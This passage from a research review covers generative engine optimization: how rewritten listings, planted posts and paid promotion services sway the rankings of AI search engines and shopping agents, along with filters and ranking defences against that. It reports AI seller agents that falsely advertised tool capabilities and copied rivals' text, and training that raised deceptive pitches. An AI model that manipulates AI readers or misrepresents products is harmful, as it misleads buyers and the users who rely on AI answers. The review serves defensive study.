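- CORE, which revises a text after seeing how a model ranks it.

Each listing had seven customer reviews, which the methods also rewrote. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok links to a brand's six pages, asked for the best product in the category, and told them to read all the pages before ranking them. Five other models received the same text directly, without web access. If the rankings were random, each listing would come first 16.7% of the time.

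| Reader | CORE's listing came first | CORE's average place | Most successful other listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | 76.3% | 1.74 | Statistics, 10.0% |
| Grok (Expert mode) | 67.5% | 2.21 | Statistics, 11.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Thinking | 66.3% | 2.01 | Original, 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, text only | 82.5% | 1.34 | Content improvement, 5.0% |
| GPT-4o, text only | 57.5% | 2.25 | Statistics, 15.0% |
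| Kimi K2.6, text only | 56.3% | 2.64 | Statistics, 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, text only | 23.8% | 2.96 | E-GEO, 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, text only | 2.6% | 5.56 | Original, 44.9% |

The Grok and Gemini results are better evidence of transfer than the ChatGPT result. The researchers used GPT-4o to rank and revise CORE's drafts, then used live rankings from ChatGPT to further revise the listings that still weren't winning. They did not tune the text on Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek, yet it did better on DeepSeek than on GPT-4o. The tuning evidently produced text that many models favour, not just GPT-4o.

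CORE's lead over the other four methods is harder to interpret because only CORE received feedback from a live engine, and three of the researchers had also helped develop it. On all three engines, every rewrite ranked higher on average than the original, but the originals were listings that a script filled in from a template, which are easier to beat than pages by a good copywriter.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked the listings almost the other way round, with CORE's last on average and the original first. CORE had earlier succeeded on Claude 4, but Jin and colleagues had tuned that text on Claude 4. Text tuned on Sonnet 5.5 might therefore succeed too, or the newer model may rank this kind of text low however well it is tuned. LIVE-GEO doesn't show which explanation is right. It also tested Claude only on supplied text, so it doesn't show how Claude would rank the pages when browsing.

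The engines agreed much less about individual brands than about CORE overall. ChatGPT and Grok put the same listing first for 66.3% of brands, ChatGPT and Gemini for 57.5%, and Grok and Gemini for 48.8%. Most of this agreement follows from how often CORE wins on every engine. If each engine had picked winners at random in its own overall proportions, the pairs would have agreed on about 53%, 52% and 47% of brands. A seller whose text wins on Grok therefore learns almost nothing about whether that text will do better than CORE's average on Gemini.

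### The order of the links

Kong and colleagues also varied how the engines received the pages. They used two fixed orders, one with the link to CORE's listing last and one with it first. In another test, they gave the engine only a link to the brand's page, and it had to open the six products from there. All figures in this table are for listings with identical prices.

| How the engine received the listings | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
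|---|---|---|---|
| Links in random order | 82.5% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| CORE's link last | 73.8% | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| CORE's link first | 93.8% | 50.0% | 28.8% |
| Brand page only | 53.8% | 70.0% | Not tested |

On ChatGPT, moving CORE's link from last to first raised its success rate by 20 points, and random order gave a rate in between. The results were stranger on Grok and Gemini, where CORE did much worse in both fixed orders than in random order. On Gemini, the E-GEO listing won slightly more often when CORE's link came last.

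The position of CORE's own link can't easily explain the Gemini results. In a random order, its link is first or last for about a third of the brands. If CORE did as badly for those brands as in the fixed orders and won for all the others, it would win about 75% overall, but it actually won 82.5%. The order of the rivals' links may also have mattered, or Gemini may have changed between runs. Either way, the 66.3% for Gemini comes from one arrangement of the links and may not hold for another.

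Each product name included its method's name, such as "CORE" or "Original", which might have influenced the engines. With neutral names, CORE's rate on ChatGPT fell from 83.8% to 76.3%, so the names account for little of its lead. When the ChatGPT test was repeated with the same links in the same order, the winner was the same for 80.0% of brands.

CORE's text has an advantage on several engines, but the test conditions made wording matter more. The products were equivalent, as in the ABxLab trials where persuasive text had the most influence, and the engines were prompted to use only the information on the pages. CORE's text might help a coffee machine much less if it competes with better or cheaper ones.

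The methods could also rewrite customer reviews, which an honest seller can't do. An automatic check of the numbers in the descriptions flagged all 80 listings with added statistics but only one of CORE's, for the claim "30% energy savings". The check didn't cover reviews or claims without numbers, so it doesn't show that the rest of CORE's text was truthful.

### A moving target

LIVE-GEO gave the engines a starting web address. On the open web, an engine first has to find a page through search, and the sources differ greatly between engines. Martinez describes two large audits from 2026. In 4,706 queries, Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the domains cited in Google's AI Overviews were missing from the top ten ordinary Google results. When they repeated the queries two months later, the pages overlapped with the first round by only 18% in AI Overviews, compared with 45% in ordinary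 search. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's results, its AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries and found that the web addresses overlapped by only 11% to 18%.

Schulte and colleagues found that when they repeated a question within 24 hours, the sources overlapped by 32% to 43%, about the same as on consecutive days, so most of the day-to-day variation doesn't come from changes on the web. Brands were somewhat more stable than sources for electronics and telecommunications, but not for sporting goods, where many interchangeable shoe brands compete.

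Studies disagree about which engine is most consistent. In Schulte and colleagues' repeated runs, Gemini's sources overlapped by 51% and Perplexity's by 28%. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found nearly the opposite, with about 30% for Gemini and 50% for Perplexity. The studies used different questions, so a seller can't assume either result will hold for questions about coffee machines.

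Recommendations also vary. *Ask Again* put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times each from two countries. Two answers from the same engine to the same question named different first items 32% of the time. Switching engines changed the answers more than asking again did, especially for open-ended questions. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini listed the buffalo race Kambala first in every answer, while Perplexity never mentioned it.

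This variation makes it hard for sellers to tell whether a rewrite worked. Suppose a coffee machine comes first in 30% of answers, and a new page raises that to 40%. By a standard calculation, the seller would need about 360 answers before the change and 360 after it for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. In *Ask Again*, when two items were within ten percentage points of each other, 25 runs identified the more frequent winner only 60% of the time. A writer model that tunes its text on a live engine has the same problem, because it may discard a good draft after one unlucky ranking.

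### Planting a concept on the live web

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested whether new pages can appear in AI search answers without anyone supplying a link. They first asked ten AI search tools 120 questions to see which websites they cited. Four of the tools mainly serve the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity), and six serve the Chinese-language web. The citations were concentrated on a few sites, many of which let ordinary people publish. Of the 22 such platforms the researchers tried, 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting.

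They then published articles on nine platforms that the tools often cited. ChatGPT drafted the articles, and the researchers edited them and added distinctive details, such as invented statistics, that they could recognize in an answer. The three topics were a made-up space engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an opinion about whether AI will replace junior programmers, and a fictional keyboard. The researchers questioned the tools every day for a week. The table's percentages count answers only from the day a tool first cited an article on the topic.

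| Planted topic | Tools that cited it | Answers that cited an article | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion about programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Fictional keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

Over the week and across all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. All four English-web tools cited an article about the made-up concept, but none cited one about the keyboard. The concept had an advantage because no other page discussed it. Many pages already covered AI and programmers, and answers about buying a keyboard can draw on pages about real keyboards.

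The failures were less common in a second round, for which the researchers invented ten more topics, including a bookstore and a television show, and published three posts about each. Posts on nine of the ten topics were cited by at least one tool, and 32.4% of all answers cited a post. Three of the topics were products that a household might buy: a smart door latch, a toy and a scented storage box. Posts about these products were cited in an average of 15% of answers, compared with 40% for the other seven topics, and no tool cited the posts about the storage box. Three products are too few for a firm conclusion, but the gap is consistent with the weak result for the keyboard.

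A tool that can describe a made-up concept when asked about it won't necessarily mention it in answer to a general question. Martinez reports that Sharma measured this difference in a study of 112 startups. ChatGPT recognized 99.4% of the startups' products by name but mentioned them in only 3.32% of its answers to general questions about their categories. Perplexity recognized 94.3% and mentioned them in 8.29% of its answers. Every answer engine could likewise describe a new coffee machine accurately but almost never mention it when people ask for a good one.

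The choice of website made a large difference. Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of articles of matching structure and length about five obscure travel destinations, and put one of each pair on a site the tools often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the frequently cited site appeared first in all five pairs. On the best of the other sites, it took 20 posts before any tool used one, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site produced no citations within a week. A manufacturer with a little-known website might therefore gain more by publishing on a frequently cited site than by improving its own page, although the researchers did not compare the two directly.

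Publishing more articles also seemed to increase citations, but with diminishing returns. A topic with one article on the Chinese platform Sohu received 24 citations, and a topic with 20 articles received 128. Each number of articles was tested on a different topic, which may explain some of the difference. When the researchers deleted their first set of articles after 11 days, the Chinese tool Doubao kept citing the ones about the made-up concept for at least another four days.

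These experiments show that model-written pages can enter live answers. They don't show how much the writing contributed, because all the articles used much the same format, with subheadings, a question-and-answer section and signs of authority such as statistics, and no comparison group had plainer text. Martinez reviewed research up to July 2026 and found no technique whose effect on whether engines find a page was stable over time and across platforms.

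Evidence that GEO brings visitors is even weaker. Martinez describes a study by Watanabe and Nakayashiki of a website that optimized some of its pages for answer engines. Visits from ChatGPT rose to 5.7 times their earlier level, but visits to the unoptimized pages also rose, to 3.5 times theirs, as ChatGPT grew. After accounting for this growth, they estimated that optimization multiplied visits by 1.82. However, a check using false dates for the change suggested that a result this large could arise by chance about 16% of the time.

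### GEO as a paid service

Companies already sell this kind of influence. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 firms that advertise GEO or closely related marketing services. Most offer to track how a client appears in answer engines' responses and to write or rewrite the client's content, and some also post it on other websites. Advertised entry prices in the English-language market run from $29 to $2,500 a month. The cheapest Chinese firm charges $280 a year. Some firms claim hundreds of clients, but their advertisements are not evidence that the services work.

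To test such a service, the researchers paid one Chinese provider $14 to promote "PedoSAT", an imaging technique they had made up. Within 28 minutes of payment, the provider published 13 posts on five websites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated invented details from it. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competition, so it is weak evidence of what $14 would do for a product with competitors, such as a coffee machine. It does show that a client needs neither technical skill nor access to a model.

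Search Engine Land describes a marketer who published a list of the best search optimization agencies in Sydney and included his own website. Within two weeks, AI tools were naming the site in answers to questions about the city's best agencies. He had no comparison site, so the list may not have been the only cause, but it resembles the ranked lists that worked in the restaurant and tour experiments.

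Virji (2026), in *The Grounding Wars Are Coming*, warns that hidden instructions are also steering AI assistants' choice of vendors without their users' knowledge. Planted instructions have worked poorly against several recent models in controlled tests, so companies may have a better chance with ordinary-looking posts, which are also harder to identify. The accounts that promoted PedoSAT had earlier posted about unrelated businesses. A person who followed Doubao's citation would have found an ordinary article on Sohu, with no sign that anyone had paid for it.

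## Markets where models write the listings and models read them

In most experiments so far, one seller changed its text while its rivals left theirs alone. But a model can rewrite a listing so cheaply that the rivals can soon do the same, and the buyer's model then has to compare listings all written by models. Buyers may benefit if these listings describe the products more exactly, but the listings may stop being useful if they make whatever claims sell.

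The closest studies of these markets use *tools*, programs that an agent calls for a task such as looking up the current price of a coffee machine. As with plugins, the agent chooses a tool by reading the vendors' descriptions. Tools suit these experiments because researchers can run them and check whether the descriptions are true.

### What one added sentence gains

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models 258 requests, each with a tool that could handle it and a copy of that tool that differed only in its description. They presented each pair in both orders because the models strongly favoured the first tool listed. When both tools had the same description, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

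The table shows how many times as often the models correctly used the tool with the edited description as the one with the original.

| Text added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 users trust the tool | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| The tool is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| The tool is the most effective one for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| The same claim, plus advice to call the tool whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
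| Several additions combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

These choices did not harm the user, because the two tools did the same thing. The advantage also depended on the rival's text, so a competitor can cancel it by adding a few sentences of its own. Across ten models, a tool with one added sentence advising models to call it whenever possible beat an unedited rival by 81.8% to 7.3%. Against a rival with the combined additions, it lost by 36.8% to 38.3%.

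### Why sellers optimize even when all of them lose

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models this rivalry as a game between two sellers. Suppose two makers of equivalent coffee machines share a market worth $100 in profit each month. Manipulating a page costs $2 and works 60% of the time. If it works for only one seller, that seller takes the whole market. If it works for neither, they split the market evenly. If it works for both, they still split it evenly, but it has lost half its value because shoppers trust the answers less. Hu's formulas then give the first seller these average profits (the numbers are illustrative):

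| | Rival leaves its page alone | Rival manipulates its page |
|---|---|---|
| Seller leaves its page alone | $50 | $20 |
| Seller manipulates its page | $78 | $39 |

Each seller earns more by manipulating, regardless of what the other does, so both manipulate and earn $39 instead of $50. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues found with planted instructions. If manipulation did not reduce the market's value, both sellers would earn $48, losing only the cost of the effort. This second case is closer to Puerto and colleagues' test, in which the average gain fell to zero once every page used the same method.

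Sellers who meet month after month may hold back for fear of retaliation. Suppose each seller leaves its page alone until the other manipulates, and then manipulates forever. The first to break the truce gains $28 that month and loses $11 in every later month. Whether this pays depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar earned next month. The truce holds if

δ ≥ (78 − 50) ÷ (78 − 39) = 0.72

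The truce therefore holds only if sellers value next month's dollar at 72 cents or more. If the rival retaliates for only one month, the threshold rises to 93 cents. Cheaper manipulation also raises it, from 72 cents to 77 if manipulation is free, so inexpensive writer models make restraint harder to sustain. When the sellers differ, the truce depends on the one with the most to gain from breaking it, such as the one with the lower cost.

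Making manipulation less effective can make sellers more likely to try it. In the example, the threshold is 0.66 when manipulation works 90% of the time and 0.75 when it works 40% of the time. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.70 would hold back at the 90% success rate but manipulate at the 40% rate, because two weak attempts rarely succeed together and so do less damage to the market. Hu also assumes that each seller can see whether the other has manipulated. Real sellers mostly see only rankings and citations, which change for many reasons, so mutual restraint would be harder to maintain than in Hu's model.

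### Rewriting with the rivals in view

Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, measured how this kind of competition affects web pages' visibility. They used the questions from the 2023 GEO experiment, in which five pages share 100 points of visibility, and rewrote between zero and four of the rival pages with a mix of known methods. An unedited page scored 18.0 on average across these levels of competition, compared with an equal share of 20.0. When all four rivals were rewritten, pages that used a single method, such as adding quotations, also scored below 20.0.

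The researchers then built a system that reads the rival pages before deciding how to rewrite a page. It can combine 15 rewriting recipes in 32,768 ways. For each training question, a search tried up to 50 combinations and measured the page's visibility in five answers per combination. A small model learned from the results to choose a combination based on the question and all five pages, and a larger model then used that combination to rewrite the page. This raised a page's score to 32.6 when its rivals were unedited and to an average of 29.9 across all levels of competition. AgenticGEO, the best earlier method in the comparison, scored 28.0 and 25.2.

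A seller in this experiment gains about 12 points by using the system and loses two by doing nothing, so sellers have a strong incentive to use it. The rivals did not use the system. If all five sellers did, their average score would have to return to 20.

The rewrites also differed more from the originals. A model's rating of how faithful the answers were to the original pages fell from 8.29 to 4.90, although the prompts prohibited invented quotations and sources. Sourirajan and colleagues point out that this rating also penalizes true additions, but did not measure how many additions were true.

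### A market of real tools

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built markets where commercially available agents wrote the listings and chose among them, and where the researchers could check the listings' claims. (They are not the team behind StealthRank.) They took ten data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from Apify, an online store for such tools. For each platform, they prepared 360 questions covering 12 pieces of information, or *fields*, about each of 30 products or accounts. A question might ask for a product's bestseller rank or an account's number of followers.

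Before the market opened, the researchers ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the Amazon questions and the second best 83%. Four could answer none, although all ten were advertised as Amazon data tools. A buyer that chose at random would succeed 28% of the time on Amazon and 35% on Instagram.

The buyers were two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, the buyer read ten tool descriptions of at most 300 characters each, in random order, and picked one tool. It saw no vendor names, usage counts or reviews, and was told in the prompt that all the tools cost the same.

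Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. The agent received the vendor's original description, a real output record from the tool, all the current descriptions, and the number of times buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. It was prompted to get selected more often in the next round, with no mention of honesty or exaggeration. All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model, and the researchers tested five models.

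They counted two kinds of inflated claim:

- An *unsupported claim* names a field that is missing from the output record the seller received.
- An *overclaimed field* is one that the tool fails to return for more than half of the 30 products or accounts.

Unsupported claims measure a seller's honesty, because the seller had the evidence in its prompt, while overclaimed fields measure its accuracy. For example, if a tool returned the stock level for the sample product but for few others, a seller that advertised stock levels would be inaccurate even though its claim was consistent with the evidence it had. The honesty measure is slightly too strict, because a field missing from one record may appear in others.

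Under all five models, the final descriptions claimed more fields than the vendors' originals, including fields that the tools mostly did not return. On Amazon, these overclaimed fields rose from 0.4 per description to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the models and to 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's final descriptions also averaged 4.7 unsupported claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, compared with at most 0.8 under any other model.

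The next table gives the share of questions for which the buyer chose a tool that could answer, averaged over the last five rounds.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon, Claude Code buying | Amazon, Codex buying | Instagram, Claude Code buying | Instagram, Codex buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendors (before any rewriting) | 88% | 89% | 74% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 91% | 92% | 78% |
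| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 83% | 89% | 92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 94% | 89% | 93% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90% | 87% | 75% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31% | 29% | 40% | 40% |

Under the first four models, competition did buyers little harm and often helped them. Buyers' success rose in 11 of the 16 markets, because descriptions that listed specific fields made it easier to match a tool to a question. Sellers could still lose business. The most capable Amazon tool's share of buyers' choices fell from about 63% to 47% under Grok and 21% under DeepSeek, but nearly all the choices it lost went to other tools that worked.

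The two buyers sometimes made very different choices. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Amazon descriptions, the most capable tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices but only 8% of Codex's. Codex still succeeded 83% of the time, the same rate it would have achieved by always using the second-best tool. The sellers may explain part of the gap, because they reacted to each buyer's choices and so wrote different descriptions in the two markets. Chance is a less likely explanation, since the most capable tool got 99% and 81% of choices in two repetitions with Claude Code.

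### When the descriptions became alike

The Gemini sellers copied the descriptions that buyers chose most. Two descriptions shared about 10% of their words on average at first and 60% to 80% by the end. In one Amazon round, six descriptions opened with the same sentence as the product tool description they copied.

Buyers could no longer tell which tool would work, so they chose the first one in the list for 61% to 79% of questions, compared with 8% to 25% in the other markets. Because the order was random, this was close to choosing at random. Tools that could answer almost nothing were never chosen at the start, but now received between a quarter and two fifths of choices. The decline came within the first five rounds in every Gemini market except the one with Codex on Instagram, where it did not come until round 11.

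One Amazon tool shows how the market rewarded false claims. It was a database of sellers' contact details and could answer none of the 360 questions. Its Gemini seller first described it accurately, and no buyer chose it. In round 4 the seller presented it as a product tool that returned prices and bestseller ranks, and buyers chose it ten times. Twice the seller went back to describing a contact database, and each time buyers stopped choosing it until the seller copied the product tools again. At its peak, buyers chose it 53 times in one round. The other four models also wrote for this tool, with Claude Code again as the buyer, but they ended up describing it as a seller database and no buyer chose it.

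Economists call a free and uncheckable statement by an interested party *cheap talk*. If every seller gains from a claim whether or not it is true, they will all make it, and the claim carries no information. Sellers then gain nothing from a product's quality. The theory predicts this for any seller that cares only about sales, but only one of the five models behaved that way. Tang and colleagues conclude that in the other markets, only the sellers' own restraint protected the buyers.

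The experiment doesn't show how robust that restraint is. All the sellers in a market used the same model, so a cautious seller never saw a rival succeed with an invented list of fields. The Gemini sellers saw this in every round after the first few of them tried it. Nobody has run a market with one Gemini seller and nine Claude sellers, which would show whether the Claude sellers still hold back when they see exaggeration succeed.

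The instructions made a large difference for sellers running on Gemini. In shorter reruns on Amazon with Claude Code as the buyer, the researchers added a sentence telling sellers to claim only the fields their tool delivers. Buyers succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 41% over the same rounds with the original prompt. When the prompt instead said that the seller's revenue depended entirely on being chosen, buyers succeeded 30% of the time. Sellers running on GPT-5.6 Sol made about the same number of unsupported claims under all three prompts. Gemini could evidently write accurate descriptions, but a vendor that profits from inaccurate ones has little reason to ask for accuracy.

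Buyers also had less protection than they might in a real market. Each question started a new session, so a buyer could not remember that a tool had failed or try another. With memory, reviews or usage counts, buyers would probably have stopped using the worst tools.

### Training a seller on its customers' reactions

The tool sellers adjusted their text between rounds, but their models did not change. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience and checked whether the training made them less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for Amazon electronics, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

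In the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for a product. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different customers, who each chose one pitch and commented on both. In one version of the training, the model learned to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. The prompts included an instruction to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the news article, depending on the task.

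The table shows the results of text feedback. Each trained model competed with its untrained version, and the gain is how far its share of choices exceeded 50%. GPT-4o checked the texts for deception. In speeches and posts, it looked for numbers not in the source.

| Task | Model | Gain | Deceptive texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
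| Sales pitches | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign speeches | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign speeches | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, most clearly in Qwen's social media posts. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention silicone.

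The paper's abstract pairs its best-known figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of all pitches, or about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, the share it judged deceptive ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, a wider spread than the reported rise.

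With a second audience, defined by traits such as age and income instead of a life story, misrepresentation in sales pitches again rose for both models and both kinds of training, in one case from 2.4% to 3.6%. Invented numbers in campaign speeches did not increase on average. The evidence linking winning to deception is therefore fairly consistent in sales, though the effect is small. In the other tasks, the effect depends on the audience.

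Training with simulated customers also made the models' writing more appealing to people. In an online survey, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou point out that simulated customers match real ones even more closely when shopping agents do the buying, because the real customers are then models too. A seller could train its writing model using the same model its customers use as the simulated customer.

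### The shop controls the order

The Gemini markets ended with buyers choosing mostly by position, and real shops decide the order of their listings. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market in which six sellers and the shop learned by trial and error what earned them the most. The sellers chose how heavily to optimize their descriptions and how much to bid for a good position, and the shop chose how much weight to give those bids. The shopping agent was a formula, not a language model, and its biases were based on published measurements such as the ACES results.

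Affonso measured the benefit to shoppers as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. When only the sellers learned and the shop ranked products by quality, this benefit rose by 9.6%. The benefit fell by 27.0% when only the shop learned, and by 37.1% when both did. Most of the harm came from the agent's preference for products near the top. In further runs with fixed rankings, the sellers' optimization helped shoppers as long as quality had at least a one-third weight in the ranking, and harmed them severely when only bids counted.

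Sellers' optimization could help in the simulation because better products earned higher margins. Their makers could afford to optimize more, so a heavily optimized description was a sign of quality. This works only if optimization is expensive enough that sellers of poor products do less of it. In the tool markets, each turn by a Gemini seller cost about one cent, and the contact database's seller could copy the best tool's description as cheaply as any other seller.

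## Defences and rules

If the seller of a useless product can copy the best description for a cent, shops and answer engines need another way to protect their users. They can filter each text, compare pages, check claims, or change how the reader model handles text. These defences can also hurt honest sellers, so a defence's success rate means little unless we also know how many honest listings it harms.

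### Filters on the text

A perplexity filter catches optimized strings but not fluent text. In the benchmark by Nimase and colleagues, fluent rewrites and tree-search messages had lower perplexity than the original listings, so a filter strict enough to stop them would reject many of the originals first.

The researchers tested two other filters. One looks for 78 promotional words and phrases, such as "top choice". The other, a model judge, looks for content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They set the judge to flag 6% of unedited listings, the same share as the keyword filter. The table shows how many places in a list of ten each edit still gained on average after the filters removed the edits they flagged.

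| Edit | No filter | Keyword filter | Model judge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank's strings | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Added statistics | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Tree search (Qwen 14B as attacker) | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The combined rewrite usually contains a listed phrase. Added statistics seldom do, but the judge tends to flag them. Using both filters helps, but together they flag 10% of honest listings, and tree search still keeps nearly half its gain. The right threshold also varies between catalogues. A threshold that flagged 5% of honest listings in four datasets flagged 43% in the fifth, which includes the coffee machines. None of the attackers had tuned their text against the judge, so a seller who did might do better.

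A filter can also have a low false-alarm rate because it flags almost nothing. *GuardAgent* (2026) reports that perplexity filters and untrained model judges can label nearly every promotional attack harmless, which makes them look very safe for honest sellers.

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looks for specific persuasive devices in listings. A model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on appeals to authority, popularity and urgency, on comparisons that disparage rivals, and on stories or arguments that lead the reader to a verdict. If any one device scores 0.8 or more, the system flags the listing and moves it to the bottom of the ranking. It records the device responsible, so the shop can give the seller a reason and the seller can appeal.

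The main test used the tailored arguments and invented reviews produced by CORE, which three of the four researchers had helped develop. The system flagged 90% of the arguments and 96% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It stopped 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed their target into the top three. A perplexity filter caught 3% to 5% of the arguments and reviews.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1.2% matters when most sellers are honest. If a shop has 10,000 listings and 100 of them are manipulated, then at these rates the system would flag about 93 of the manipulated listings and 119 of the honest ones. More than half of the sellers it demoted would be honest.

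The system also misses text that persuades without relying heavily on any of the devices. It flagged 2% to 3% of rewrites that added statistics or a confident tone. It flagged one of 120 texts that listed every conceivable user and use for a product, though these texts improved the product's rank in 17.5% of cases. When the researchers cut CORE's texts to the length of an honest description, fewer reached the top three, but the system stopped few of those that did.

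### Rewriting every listing before the comparison

A shop can also neutralize all seller text without identifying which listings have been manipulated. Yu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, having a model paraphrase every listing in a neutral tone and cutting every listing to 500 characters. The table compares both with their own system. The last two rows come from a separate test of general GEO rewrites.

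| Outcome | Paraphrase all | Shorten all | Demote flagged listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful CORE attacks stopped (of 105) | 98 | 104 | 104 |
| Honest listings pushed out of the top three (of 1,078) | 43 | 48 | 6 |
| Successful rewrites that fabricate or inflate, stopped (of 51) | 35 | 30 | 10 |
| Honest style rewrites pushed out of the top three (of 44) | 30 | 25 | 0 |

The second row understates the loss, because most of the 1,078 listings were never in the top three. The tests covered 120 lists, so at most 360 honest listings could have lost a top-three place. Paraphrasing pushed about one in eight of these out of the top three, compared with fewer than one in fifty for the system that demotes only flagged listings.

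Neutral paraphrasing stops more kinds of manipulation because it doesn't depend on detecting them. But it also removes the advantage of a clear description, and a shortened listing may lose details a buyer needs. False claims also survive paraphrasing unless they are dropped by accident.

### Comparing pages with one another

Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, start from the idea that a page planted to answer a question often resembles the question more than it resembles other pages on the subject. Their system retrieves ten pages and calculates a link between every two of them:

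link = similarity of the two pages − 0.4 × (sum of each page's similarity to the question)

A negative result counts as no link. The system then repeatedly divides each page's score among the pages it is linked to, much as Google's original PageRank did with links between websites. Pages that resemble many others get high scores, and the system passes the top five to the reader model.

The paper's headline figure is a cut of up to 80% in successful attacks, though some of its individual results are larger. On one set of questions, with one false page planted for GPT-3.5 Turbo to read, the defence cut the share of replies containing the attacker's answer from 55.7% to 3.0%.

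The defence reduced the share of correct answers on questions that require combining facts from several pages, from 64.3% to 50.0% even with no attack. A page that supplies the one missing fact probably loses its place because it differs too much from the others. In a shop, the same could happen to the only coffee machine page that gives a measured noise level.

The experiments covered factual questions, not product listings, and some of the planted pages began with a copy of the question, which made them easy to isolate. A persuasive coffee machine page would probably be harder to isolate because it looks much like its rivals' pages. The method also assumes that false pages are a minority. Several fabricated pages that agree with one another could raise each other's scores, and pages of this kind worked best in SearchGEO.

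### Checking claims

Comparing a listing with the product's specifications would expose a false capacity or a made-up test result. LIVE-GEO's automatic check of numbers was a simple version of this, and the researchers who studied tool markets went further by running every tool. Running software takes little effort, but a shop can't easily test every coffee machine it sells. Yu and colleagues' system checks only one kind of claim against the catalogue, by looking for boasts that contradict the product's star rating. They conclude that a complete defence also needs to check a listing's claims against the buyer's request and the catalogue.

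Such checks would do little about omissions, which worked better than false claims on three of SafeGEO's models. They could also hurt a small maker whose true claim doesn't appear in any database.

The open web often has no catalogue to check claims against. Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Counter-GEO-Bench*, tested whether existing safety filters can stop false claims there. They took questions from the 2023 GEO experiment, each with five web pages, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite one page in two ways. The honest version improved the structure and tone but kept the facts. The false version made the same kind of improvements but added a targeted false claim, supported by invented authorities and citations. Automatic quality checks and a human review reduced 1,000 questions to 247.

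The pairing shows whether a filter reacts to the false claim or just to the polish. The researchers split the pages into passages, ran them through retrieval and reranking, and gave the 12 top-ranked passages to a reader model. An answer scored 1 if it asserted the false claim, 0.5 if it hedged and 0 if it was correct. The table averages these scores over three open reader models.

| Defence | What it checks | Attack success |
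|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7% |
| Granite Guardian | Whether a passage is harmful | 54.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Whether a passage breaks safety rules | 52.5% |
| NeMo Self-Check | Whether the retrieved pages support the answer | 51.1% (two models) |
| C-GEO Guard | Whether a passage resembles known false rewrites | 29.2% |

The two safety filters did little because a false claim about a product or a historical date is neither toxic nor dangerous. NeMo compares the answer with the pages it came from, and a page that contains a false claim supports an answer that repeats it. With one reader model, NeMo rejected 12 answers based on the original pages and only 8 based on the false ones. With another model, NeMo refused to answer 98.4% of questions even when nothing was wrong, so the researchers left that result out of the average.

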